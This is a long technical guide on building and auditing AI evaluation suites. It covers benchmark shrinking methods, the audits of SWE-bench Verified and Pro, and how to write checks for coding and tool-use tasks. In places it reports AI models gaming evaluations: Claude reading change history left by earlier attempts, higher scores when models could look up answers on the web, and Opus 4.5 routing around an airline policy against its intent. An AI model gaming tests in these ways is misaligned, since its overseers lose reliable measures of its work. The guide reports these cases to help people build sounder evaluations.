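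Keeping only tasks of intermediate difficulty can preserve the ranking of agents while changing their scores. Suppose that every agent passes 40 tasks in a 100-task benchmark and no agent passes another 10. The remaining 50 are of intermediate difficulty and form the reduced set. If agent A passes 30 of these and agent B passes 20, they score 60% and 40% on the reduced set but 70% and 60% on the full one. The gap between them is 20 points on the reduced set and 10 on the full set. A formula for converting reduced-set scores to full scores that was fitted to one group of agents may not work for the next. If a new harness makes every agent fail eight of the 40 easy tasks, full scores drop by eight points but reduced-set scores do not change.

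That last case is why the 30–70% rule suits a capability suite but is wrong for a regression suite. The rule removes easy tasks, and customers will complain if the model starts failing them.

### Two ways to shrink a large benchmark

The rule needs relatively few earlier runs of the full benchmark. Ndzomga suggests 5 to 10 for a first estimate and about 15 for a stable one. Two other methods get more information from each task but need far more data.

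Representative examples preserve a benchmark's scores as well as its ranking of models. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used the published results of 395 models to group questions that the same models tended to get right. It kept one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size, so a question from a group of 280 in a 14,000-question benchmark counts for 2% of the score. A statistical model like the one in the previous section, but with several abilities for each language model instead of one, then estimates how the language model being tested would have done on the remaining questions.

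On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, 100 questions chosen this way predicted the scores of newer models to within about two percentage points on average. Because easy and hard questions count in the same proportions as in the full set, the result is on the same scale as a full MMLU score. A two-point error is small enough for placing a model on a leaderboard, but too large for choosing between two models a point apart.

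The method depends on new models succeeding and failing in the same patterns as old ones. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, grouping questions by right and wrong answers became less reliable, while grouping them by fitted difficulty and required abilities was less affected. The researchers still recommend updating the selection regularly because a rapid rise in ability could make the estimates inaccurate.

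Adaptive selection chooses questions separately for each model. Hofmann and colleagues start every model on the same question. After each answer, they re-estimate the model's ability and choose the question that is most informative at that level. A right answer generally leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier one, as in many computerized exams for people.

They judged the method by how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank predicted by adaptive selection was off by 10 places on average, compared with 20 for plain accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, so adaptive selection helps most when the test is short. It also avoids mislabelled questions. In a hundred MMLU questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled ones on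 average and adaptive selection 0.01, because questions with wrong answer keys tend to do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones and so carry little information.

Adaptive selection works poorly for models stronger than any in its reference data. Questions that no earlier model answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and the method then has no basis for choosing among them.

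In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to 16 adaptively chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 tests it had not taken, with an average error below 7 percentage points. To make this possible, they had run 65 models on 109,564 questions, collecting about seven million answers.

The shop has no comparable set of results. Nobody outside the company has run its tasks or can contribute results, because the suite is kept private to stop models from learning the answers. Running the 102 models that Hofmann and colleagues relied on would cost around $3,800 at the shop's rates, for one attempt per task. It would also be pointless, since a suite of thirty tasks hardly needs shrinking. For a new private suite, the team will have to use rough pass rates from a pilot, which it can improve by keeping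 the results of every later run.

### Aider's polyglot benchmark

Aider, a tool for writing code with a language model, has a benchmark that its maintainers deliberately made harder. An earlier version used Python exercises from Exercism, a website where people practise programming. The model got two tries at each exercise, and saw the output of the failed tests before the second. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 54.1% of the exercises on the first try and a record 68.4% within two (Aider, 2024), so allowing a second try made the benchmark easier and raised the score by about 14 points.

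The replacement, which the Ecosyste.ms copy of its documentation dates to December 2024, covers six programming languages. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, each of the 225 exercises had been solved by at most three of seven top coding models, and the aim was to bring the best models' scores down to between 5% and 50%. The replacement kept the two-try rule. An exercise counts as solved only if all its tests pass by the second try, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*.

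The best scores soon rose above that range. Epoch AI's model profile *o1* gives 62% for OpenAI's o1, which was released in the same month as the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the lead in February 2025 with 64.9%, according to Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 88% for GPT-5.

The top score was still 88% in Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of Aider's leaderboard updated in June 2026. The next three scores were 86.7%, 84.9% and 83.1%, and the gap between first and second place is three exercises. The leaderboard may lack models newer than Aider's last test run, so 88% is not a reliable estimate of what the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

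The harness mattered as much as the model. Bystrakova (2025), in *Refact.ai Agent + Claude 3.7 Sonnet tops Aider's polyglot benchmark*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.3% in Refact.ai's own agent, 28 points above its result in Aider. Selecting exercises that seven models failed had set the difficulty for those models in Aider, but the models and the harness soon changed. The exercises are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the solutions during training. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the climb came from that.

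### What selecting on failure costs

Keeping only the tasks that most models fail raises the share of broken tasks in a suite. Suppose a team writes 100 tasks, five of which no model can pass because of a faulty check, and keeps those that at most three of seven models solve. If 30 of the 95 sound tasks qualify, the new suite has 35 tasks, and the share of broken ones rises from 5% to 14%. No model can then score above 86%, and the team may mistake the missing 14% for room to improve.

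The 30–70% rule removes these tasks, because their pass rate is zero, but it can keep tasks whose results are random. If models pick either date in the two-date notice about equally often, the pass rate is near 50%, so it can't be used alone to distinguish this task from one of ideal difficulty. If the stronger models in the pilot pass the task more often than the weak one does, the results may not be random, but with four models that is only a hint. The two-expert test is more dependable here.

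Choosing exercises because certain models failed them also biases the comparison against those models. If seven equally able models each have an even chance of solving every exercise, independently of the others, half of the exercises will be solved by three models or fewer. On a suite made up of only those exercises, the seven models will average 34%, while an equally able eighth model would be expected to score 50%.

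The size of the bias depends on why the models failed. If it was bad luck, a fresh run would bring the seven back up to 50% and the bias would disappear. If each model has its own lasting weaknesses, the filter has selected exercises that expose them, and fresh runs will not help. Real exercises also differ in difficulty, so many of those that survive the filter are hard for every model and the bias is smaller than 16 points. But it always favours the new model, and may explain some of its lead over the reference models on a benchmark like Aider's.

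The shop's support queue introduces the same bias, because every complaint in it is a failure of the current version. A suite built from those complaints will make almost any replacement look like an improvement. At the least, the team should rerun the old version alongside the new one, instead of counting the old version's original failures as its results. The team can also take some hard tasks from the failures of other models in the pilot, and some from difficult requests that no model has tried yet.

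Selecting tasks that the current version passes has the opposite effect. A task it passes 80% of the time may enter the regression suite after passing in the pilot, then fail at the next release even though nothing has changed. Requiring five passes out of five cuts the chance of admitting such a task to 33%. A task with a 90% pass rate will still get in more often than not, so the team will have to remove some unreliable tasks later as it finds them.

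### A mix for the shop's thirty tasks

The table below shows a reasonable choice for the shop, with the tasks in each column divided evenly among coding, tool use and instruction following.

| Result of the current version in the pilot | As a regression suite | As a capability suite |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every attempt, and so does the weak model | 20 | 0 |
| Passes every attempt, but the weak model often fails | 10 | 0 |
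| Passes more than 70% of attempts, but not all | 0 | 0 |
| Passes 30–70% | 0 | 20 |
| Passes 10–30% | 0 | 10 |
| Passes less than 10% | 0 | 0 |

The twenty easiest regression tasks are meant to catch outright breakage, such as a prompt that has lost its returns policy. The other ten are closer to the model's limits, so their pass rates fall sooner when the model gets worse. With the formula from the previous section and a discrimination of 1, a model three units above a task's difficulty passes it 95% of the time, and 88% after losing one unit of ability. For a task five units below the model, the same loss lowers the pass rate only from 99% to 98%. The harder tasks also cause more false alarms. Ten tasks with a 95% pass rate will produce at least one chance failure in about 40% of runs, so the team should rerun a failed task before blaming the new version.

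The capability suite leans towards hard tasks because the next version will probably be better. A one-unit improvement raises a 70% pass rate on a task to 86%, which leaves little room to measure further gains, while it raises a 30% pass rate to 54%. Suppose the current version averages 50% on the twenty tasks of medium difficulty and 20% on the ten harder ones. It would then pass about 12 of the 30, and a version one unit better would pass about 19 and score higher in roughly 95% of comparisons. Tasks that no model passes stay out of the suite until a person who has seen only the instructions has solved them.

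Tasks that the current version passes 70% to 95% of the time are poorly suited to both detecting regressions and measuring improvement. They fail too often by chance for a failure to be a reliable warning, and a better model will soon pass nearly all of them. A pilot of 60 tasks will include many of these, so the shop may not find enough suitable tasks for either column. If it can run only thirty tasks, it could take twenty from the regression column and ten from the capability column, and report the two results separately. The twenty regression tasks matter more for this afternoon's decision.

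## Writing the checks for coding tasks

A pilot's pass rates are only as accurate as the verdicts they are computed from. Programs produce the verdicts for coding tasks, and anyone with access to these programs can rerun and inspect them. Auditors who did this found serious faults in two of the best-known coding benchmarks.

### The instalment bug as a task

Most coding benchmarks follow the layout of SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of tasks from 12 projects that includes all of SWE-bench Verified. The shop can likewise build its instalment task from a bug that its programmers have already fixed.

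The task starts from the shop's repository (its code and the record of every past change) as it stood just before the fix. The instruction is a tidied version of the bug report and includes the two rules for a correct split: the instalments must add up to the price, and no two may differ by more than a cent. If the hidden tests call a function by name, the instruction must give that name.

The model works in a container, a sealed-off Linux system that the harness creates for the attempt. In the typical setup that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the model gets a command line and editing tools but no network access. Epoch AI deletes the change history after the bug report, because it contains the human fix. It also instructs the model in the prompt not to change the tests. Otherwise the model might rename a function, update the visible tests to match, and then fail hidden tests that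 still use the old name.

When the model stops, the harness runs two groups of tests. The tests for the fix fail on the old code and should now pass. The regression tests passed before and should still pass. An attempt at a SWE-bench task passes only if every test in both groups passes.

The team sorts the tests into these groups by running them on the unfixed code. A test that splits $10.00 in three fails there, so it belongs with the tests for the fix. A test that splits $9.00 in three passes because there is no remainder to lose. It can catch a fix that breaks splits without a remainder, but it cannot show that the model fixed anything. If all the hidden tests were like that one, a model that did nothing would pass.

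### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a correct solution that the check rejects. A false pass is a wrong solution that it accepts.

Some CORE-Bench checks wrongly rejected 96.12, which a tolerance of 0.005 would have prevented. The shop can avoid this problem in its instalment task by comparing whole numbers of cents.

False failures put a ceiling on the score. Suppose two of the shop's ten coding tasks have checks that reject every correct solution. A perfect model then scores 80%. A model that solves the eight sound tasks 95% of the time averages 7.6 passes and 2.4 failures, and the faulty checks cause five-sixths of those failures. If the next version solves the sound tasks 99% of the time, its average rises only to 7.9 passes, and the faulty checks cause 96% of its failures.

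False passes raise the minimum score. If two checks accept anything, even the weakest model gets two passes. False passes are also harder to find than false failures, because someone eventually investigates a task that strong models keep failing, while a false pass looks like a real one.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

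The audit covered 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour missing from the description. A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes one bug in a root-finding function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. A further 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

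By these figures, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the models had stopped improving. The true number of flawed tasks may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. The 59.4% rate should not be applied to those, though, because tasks that a strong model fails are much more likely to be broken.

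For the original selection in 2024, OpenAI kept 500 of 1,699 candidate tasks. Three experts had independently examined each candidate, but they missed the flaws. Epoch AI had previously estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

Some models scored above the ceiling by using memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

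OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a changed file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the new line of code and its line number. These examples show that the models' training data included some of the material, but OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model could recall.

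Memorization and faulty checks make each other worse. When the tests require a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model trained on the fix can reproduce the name, while other models have to guess it. A broken task can therefore favour one model over another regardless of which writes better code.

A smaller sample suggests fewer problems with the checks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution in only one task, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers were also deciding whether they would accept each change, which takes more than working code. And a flawed test can reject an attempt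 that was wrong anyway, so the share of flawed tasks will usually be larger than the share of wrong verdicts.

### Its successor fared no better

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

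An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Other audits also found that the problem is large. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, which reviews the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, and it counted attempts, whereas the other audits counted tasks.

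A model could score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% of its tasks broken partly because some of the broken tasks make passing easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little and would pass an incomplete fix. Subtracting those leaves about 25% of tasks that are likely to reject good work, which puts the ceiling near 75%.

Looking up the answer explains more of the high scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could reach the web and the project's later history, and 73.0% when it could not. Only the lower score fits under the rough ceiling. That fit may be partly luck, because models can still pass some badly written tasks.

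### Tests that accept wrong code

Insufficient testing is an old problem in coding benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, had fewer than eight tests per problem on average. In 2023 the EvalPlus project increased the number of tests about 80-fold, and the larger set caught many wrong programs that the original had passed. Some models also changed places in the ranking.

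Suppose the hidden tests for the instalment bug try only $10.00 in three parts, which leaves a remainder of one cent. Code that adds one cent to the first instalment whenever the price does not divide evenly would pass. But an $11.00 order leaves a remainder of two cents, so the customer would pay only $10.99. Code that adds the whole remainder to the last instalment would also pass, but it would split $11.00 into $3.66, $3.66 and $3.68, which differ by two cents. A test with $11.00 would catch both mistakes.

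OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed most on how often tests checked too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-based review. A model used to look for such tests will probably miss some.

Even a thorough test set can give a false pass if the model can find the answer in its environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier attempts at the same task. The harness should therefore build a new container for every attempt and delete it afterwards. Leftover files can also cause false failures by filling up a disk or breaking an installation, so that several attempts fail for the same reason, unrelated to the model.

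### Memory, time and changing software

The machine running the task can affect the verdict even when the tests are sound. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes measurements at Anthropic on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which lists the recommended memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

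| Resources per task | Infrastructure errors | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended, as a hard limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

If memory is capped at the recommended amount, a brief spike in use kills the attempt. Tripling the limit removed most of these crashes but barely changed the pass rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory began to make tasks easier. One task is to fit a statistical model to data, and some language models begin by installing a set of large data-science packages. The limit affects which language model looks better on this task, because the installation works with plenty of memory but crashes with little, while a language model that writes the mathematics from scratch can carry on.

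The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the pass rate by 1.54 points. Segato advises treating leaderboard gaps under 3 points with suspicion unless both models ran on matching, documented set-ups.

Time limits also affect pass rates. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised pass rates by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that kept timing out. Chance adds further variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single runs of SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

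A working task can also break without anyone changing it. Terminal-Bench (2026) published a revision that repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Nine had relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight did not allow enough resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One of these asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for the output of a different database system. After the repairs, no task remained that every model failed.

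Large benchmarks often omit tasks that won't run. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for two of its models. Omitting so few tasks hardly matters in a benchmark of that size. Leaving out Epoch AI's 16 would move GPT-5 Mini's published score from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the shop's suite, one task that fails because a package server is down lowers the overall score by 3.3 points and the coding score by 10.

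The shop can remove much of this noise with little effort. It should run the old and new versions on the same kind of machine on the same afternoon, instead of comparing today's result with last month's. It can start with a memory limit of about three times what the reference solution needs. The harness should record crashes separately from failed tests, so that somebody can investigate each crash and rerun the attempt.

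### What passing the tests leaves out

Code can pass every test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers. In METR's main study, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. Most of the changes had passed the SWE-bench tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes they reviewed, though their projects had accepted all of them years before. METR therefore scaled its figures to that rate, and the models' scores were still 24 points lower than the test results on average. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke something elsewhere or did not fix the bug, and the tests had wrongly passed them. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the models could respond to the reviewer's comments,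 as a human programmer would.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and less serious quality issues. A change that fails any blocker scores zero.

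Hidden tests cover only some of these criteria. The harness also runs the model's new tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Another check limits which files the model may change and how many lines it may change. A language model judges whether the code follows the project's conventions. For open-ended tasks, a language model can also adjust the hidden tests to fit the names a solution has chosen, which would have prevented the false failure over `get_annotation`. However, these adjustments could also hide a real fault in the code.

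One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and then wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees what the maintainer wanted, so a hurried reviewer might have accepted the code. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the attempt failed.

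Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer from the code. For example, a bug report may mention one place where a calculation goes wrong when another has the same mistake. In the shop's case, the function that splits a refund between two cards might lose a cent in the same way as the instalments. Tests based only on the bug report would not detect this second mistake.

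At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. The eight models in Cognition's comparison scored between 17.7% and 45.5%, compared with 43.9% to 54.6% on the previous version. Changes that pass all the blockers can still lose points for quality, so the share that pass must be at least as high as the score, and the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

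A low top score may also include false failures, as happened with SWE-bench. Cognition has taken more care than most. In review, it often found subtle edge cases in solutions taken from the original projects, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the project's own change. It also has the maintainers try to get wrong solutions past their own checks. But the company keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them, so outsiders cannot audit them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

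At 40 hours per task, ten such tasks would take one of the shop's programmers about ten weeks. But two of the ideas take almost no work. The shop can run the model's own tests on the old code, and it can fail any change that touches files it should not touch. For the rest, a programmer can read the changes that passed. Reading ten short fixes takes perhaps an hour, and the team need not repeat it for every minor release.

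### Validating a check before trusting it

The shop can test a new check in an afternoon, mostly without paying for any model.

1. Run the check on the untouched code. The tests for the fix should fail and the regression tests should pass.
2. Run it ten times on the reference solution, with a new container each time. A single failure means that the tests or the environment are unreliable. Ten passes are encouraging but no guarantee, since a check that wrongly fails one attempt in ten would get through this step 35% of the time.
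3. Write a wrong solution on purpose. Lu and colleagues have the task's author play a lazy or hostile programmer who wants a pass without doing the work. For the instalments, that could be either of the two bad fixes above. If one gets through, add the test that would have caught it.
4. Ask a colleague to solve the task in a different way, working only from the instruction. If the check rejects a good solution, loosen the tests or put the missing requirement into the instruction.
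5. In the pilot, read a few of the passes as well as the failures. Look for crashes, guesses at names that the instruction never gave, and answers copied from somewhere the model should not have been able to look.
6. Save the final code from every attempt. Terminal-Bench uses a sensible rule for later repairs: after a change to the check alone, regrade the saved attempts, and after a change to the instruction, the tools or the resources, run the models again.

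## Writing the checks for tool use and instruction following

The checks for coding tasks run the model's code, but the shop's other twenty tasks produce no code to run. A conversation about a return produces a changed database and a record of the model's actions, and a summary task produces only text.

### Four layers of a tool call

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order. The model writes the function's name and its arguments (the values to run it with), and the harness runs the function and returns the result. A check can examine these calls in four layers. The table applies them to the task in which a customer wants to return a kettle and keep the toaster.

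| Layer | What the check examines | A failure in the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the model call a tool when it should have? | It tells the customer that her refund is on its way, but calls nothing |
| Choice | Did it call the right tool? | It cancels the whole order instead of returning one item |
| Arguments | Are the values valid? | It writes "kettle" where the function needs an item number |
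| Final state | Is the database correct afterwards? | The kettle's refund goes to a gift card instead of her credit card |

A tool call can have valid arguments that are still wrong. Each tool has a schema, which describes the arguments it accepts. A program that checks calls against the schema can reject the word "kettle" where an item number is required, but it will accept the toaster's number when the kettle's was needed. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, gives a worse example in *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), taken from τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was asked to remove a passenger called Sophia from a booking. It first tried to change a reservation for a "John Doe" who was not in the data, using a reservation number nobody had given it, and these arguments satisfied the schema.

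The final state should therefore decide whether the attempt passes. The other layers help to explain a failure, and they are easier to check because they require only a recorded request, not a database. They can also catch mistakes that may leave no trace in the database, such as skipping a required identity check before a refund. Anthropic's guide combines several kinds of check in an example refund task. The refund must appear as processed and the ticket as resolved, the record must include calls that verify identity and send a confirmation, and the conversation may take at most ten turns.

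### Grading the result instead of the route

A check that requires the model to repeat a fixed sequence of calls can fail correct solutions. Suppose the reference solution for the kettle looks up the customer, opens the order, reads the returns policy and then makes the refund. The three lookups can come in any of six orders with the same result, but an exact-sequence check accepts only one. It also fails an agent that reads the policy twice. Anthropic found such checks too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. Where order matters, as with verifying identity before paying, the check can test only the order of those two calls.

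τ²-bench avoids this problem by running the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database and comparing the result with the agent's database. But a final-state check can still reject a reasonable solution if the task's author thought of only one acceptable ending.

This happened to Claude Opus 4.5 on some of the airline tasks. The simulated airline forbade changes to basic economy tickets, so the checks were written for an agent that would refuse and leave the database unchanged. But the policy also allowed basic economy passengers to pay for a higher cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. In some attempts the model upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. In others it cancelled the booking and made a new one. Both approaches left the database different from the reference, so the attempts failed.

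In its guide, Anthropic describes this as the model finding a better solution for the user. In the system card for Opus 4.5, a report published with the model in November 2025, it says the model followed the letter of the policy against its apparent intent. Two experts could reasonably disagree about the verdict, so the task fails the two-expert test described earlier. The behaviour stopped when a sentence was added to say that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a change. If the shop doesn't exchange sale items, its policy should likewise say whether a customer may return one and buy another.

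Faults like this can hide a difference between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. The corrections also fixed other errors, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to compare models.

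The first τ-bench had similar problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the leaderboard built by Kapoor and colleagues, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys contained the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights when the policy did not allow it.

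Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, included many community fixes in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. It also added a harder banking section, in which models must also find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. Leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra reports that the best model at release, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four attempts. Even when the harness supplied the right documents, the best result was about 40%.

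### What a final-state check can miss

A customer also needs correct information, so τ²-bench searches the agent's messages for required text. In one of OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five bookings but told the customer she had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it rightly failed the task. But the check looks for the exact digits "23553", so it would also reject "$23,552.50". The shop can avoid this by extracting the amounts from each reply and comparing them as numbers, with a stated tolerance.

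Refusal tasks have the opposite problem. When the correct action is to change nothing, any agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. An agent that transfers every customer to a human would pass every refusal task, and would score 30% if three of the shop's ten tool-use tasks are refusals. Requiring the reply to state the return deadline would stop an agent from passing the late-return task by doing nothing.

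The simulated customer can also cause errors. OpenRouter reports that the customer sometimes ends a conversation early, reveals its hidden instructions or keeps a stuck agent talking until the 200-step limit. Changing the customer model shifts the scores, so the shop must use the same customer model to test the old and new versions.

Checking that the database is correct also doesn't measure how much effort the customer had to make. In Han, Fang and colleagues' *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, people compared pairs of successful bookings and chose the more efficient one. An extra message to the customer counted against an agent about twice as much as an extra tool call. The judgements were hard to predict when two bookings differed only in tool calls, perhaps because an extra call can be a useful check. A limit on turns is therefore easier to justify than a limit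 on tool calls.

### Measuring when a model calls a tool

Anthropic's web-search test, which mixes questions that need a search with questions that do not, concerns the timing layer.

Suppose a team writes ten questions of each kind. A model that searches every time makes all ten necessary searches, so its recall, the share of necessary calls that it made, is 100%. Its precision, the share of its calls that were necessary, is only 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

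F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This model's F1 is 67%. A model that makes eight of the ten necessary searches and one unnecessary one has a precision of 89%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 84%. A model that never searches has an F1 of zero. The team should still look at precision and recall separately, because searching too much and searching too little require opposite changes to the prompt.

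### The Kimi vendor checks

Moonshot AI uses F1 to check whether other companies are running its Kimi models correctly. Anyone can download the models, and many vendors sell access to them. Users had reported strange benchmark results, which were often caused by a vendor's wrong settings. Tests then revealed further differences between vendors and the official service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the set of checks that the company released in April 2026.

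| Part | What it tests | Score on the official service |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the service enforces the required settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is | Every test must pass before the others start |
| OCRBench | Image handling, in a five-minute test | 91.0% |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images for the model | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Very long answers, which expose memory faults and damage from storing the model's numbers less precisely | 98.4% |
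| K2VV ToolCall | The timing of tool calls and the form of their arguments | Serves as the reference |
| SWE-bench | Complete coding tasks | Not included in the public release |

Running everything in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. That is short enough for an overnight run before a release, but far longer than the shop's one-hour budget.

AIME is nearly exhausted as a measure of ability, but it is still useful for checking whether a vendor has deployed a model correctly. A correct deployment of this Kimi model should score close to 98%. The official figure averages 32 attempts at each of the thirty problems, so luck has little effect on it. If a vendor scores 90%, something is probably wrong with its servers.

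The tool-call part replays recorded conversations and compares the vendor's response with the official one. The version for EvalScope, an open-source testing tool, is called *K2-Vendor-Verifier* and contains 2,000 requests, half of the original set. In one conversation, a user wonders whether a picture is still scarce if anyone can download it. The model could search the web, but the official service replied without searching, and a faithful copy should do the same.

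The first measure, trigger similarity, is the F1 score with the official decisions as the answer key. The rough minimum of 0.73 allows for some disagreement, which is presumably normal even between two correct deployments because these models choose their words partly at random. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the schema. No tool runs, so neither measure shows whether a task would have succeeded. Because the official service is the standard, a vendor that copies its mistakes gets full credit.

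### The vLLM case

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what this test found in vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models. The author sent the 4,000 requests of an earlier version to a Kimi K2 model on vLLM. The official service had made 1,286 successful tool calls with no schema errors. The vLLM deployment made 218, or 17% as many, although it was running a public release of the same model family.

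There were three causes, all in the software around the model:

- **A missing marker.** The prompt should have ended with a marker that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those settings that Kimi's formatting code declared by name, and the setting for this marker was not among them. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
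- **A garbled history.** When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list containing an empty piece of text. Kimi's formatting code expected plain text and printed the list itself into the prompt.
- **A strict parser.** Kimi labels its calls in the form "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser expected a full stop in the label, and discarded a usable call when it found none. The official service avoids this by rewriting old labels first.

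The author found the missing marker by building the prompt by hand and sending it directly to the model, which removed most of the failures. The post gives two figures for successful calls after the fixes, 1,007 in its table and 971 in its text. The larger figure fits the table's other numbers (1,325 calls minus 318 with schema errors), and the smaller may come from another run. Both figures are more than four times the deployment's original count and about three-quarters of the official number.

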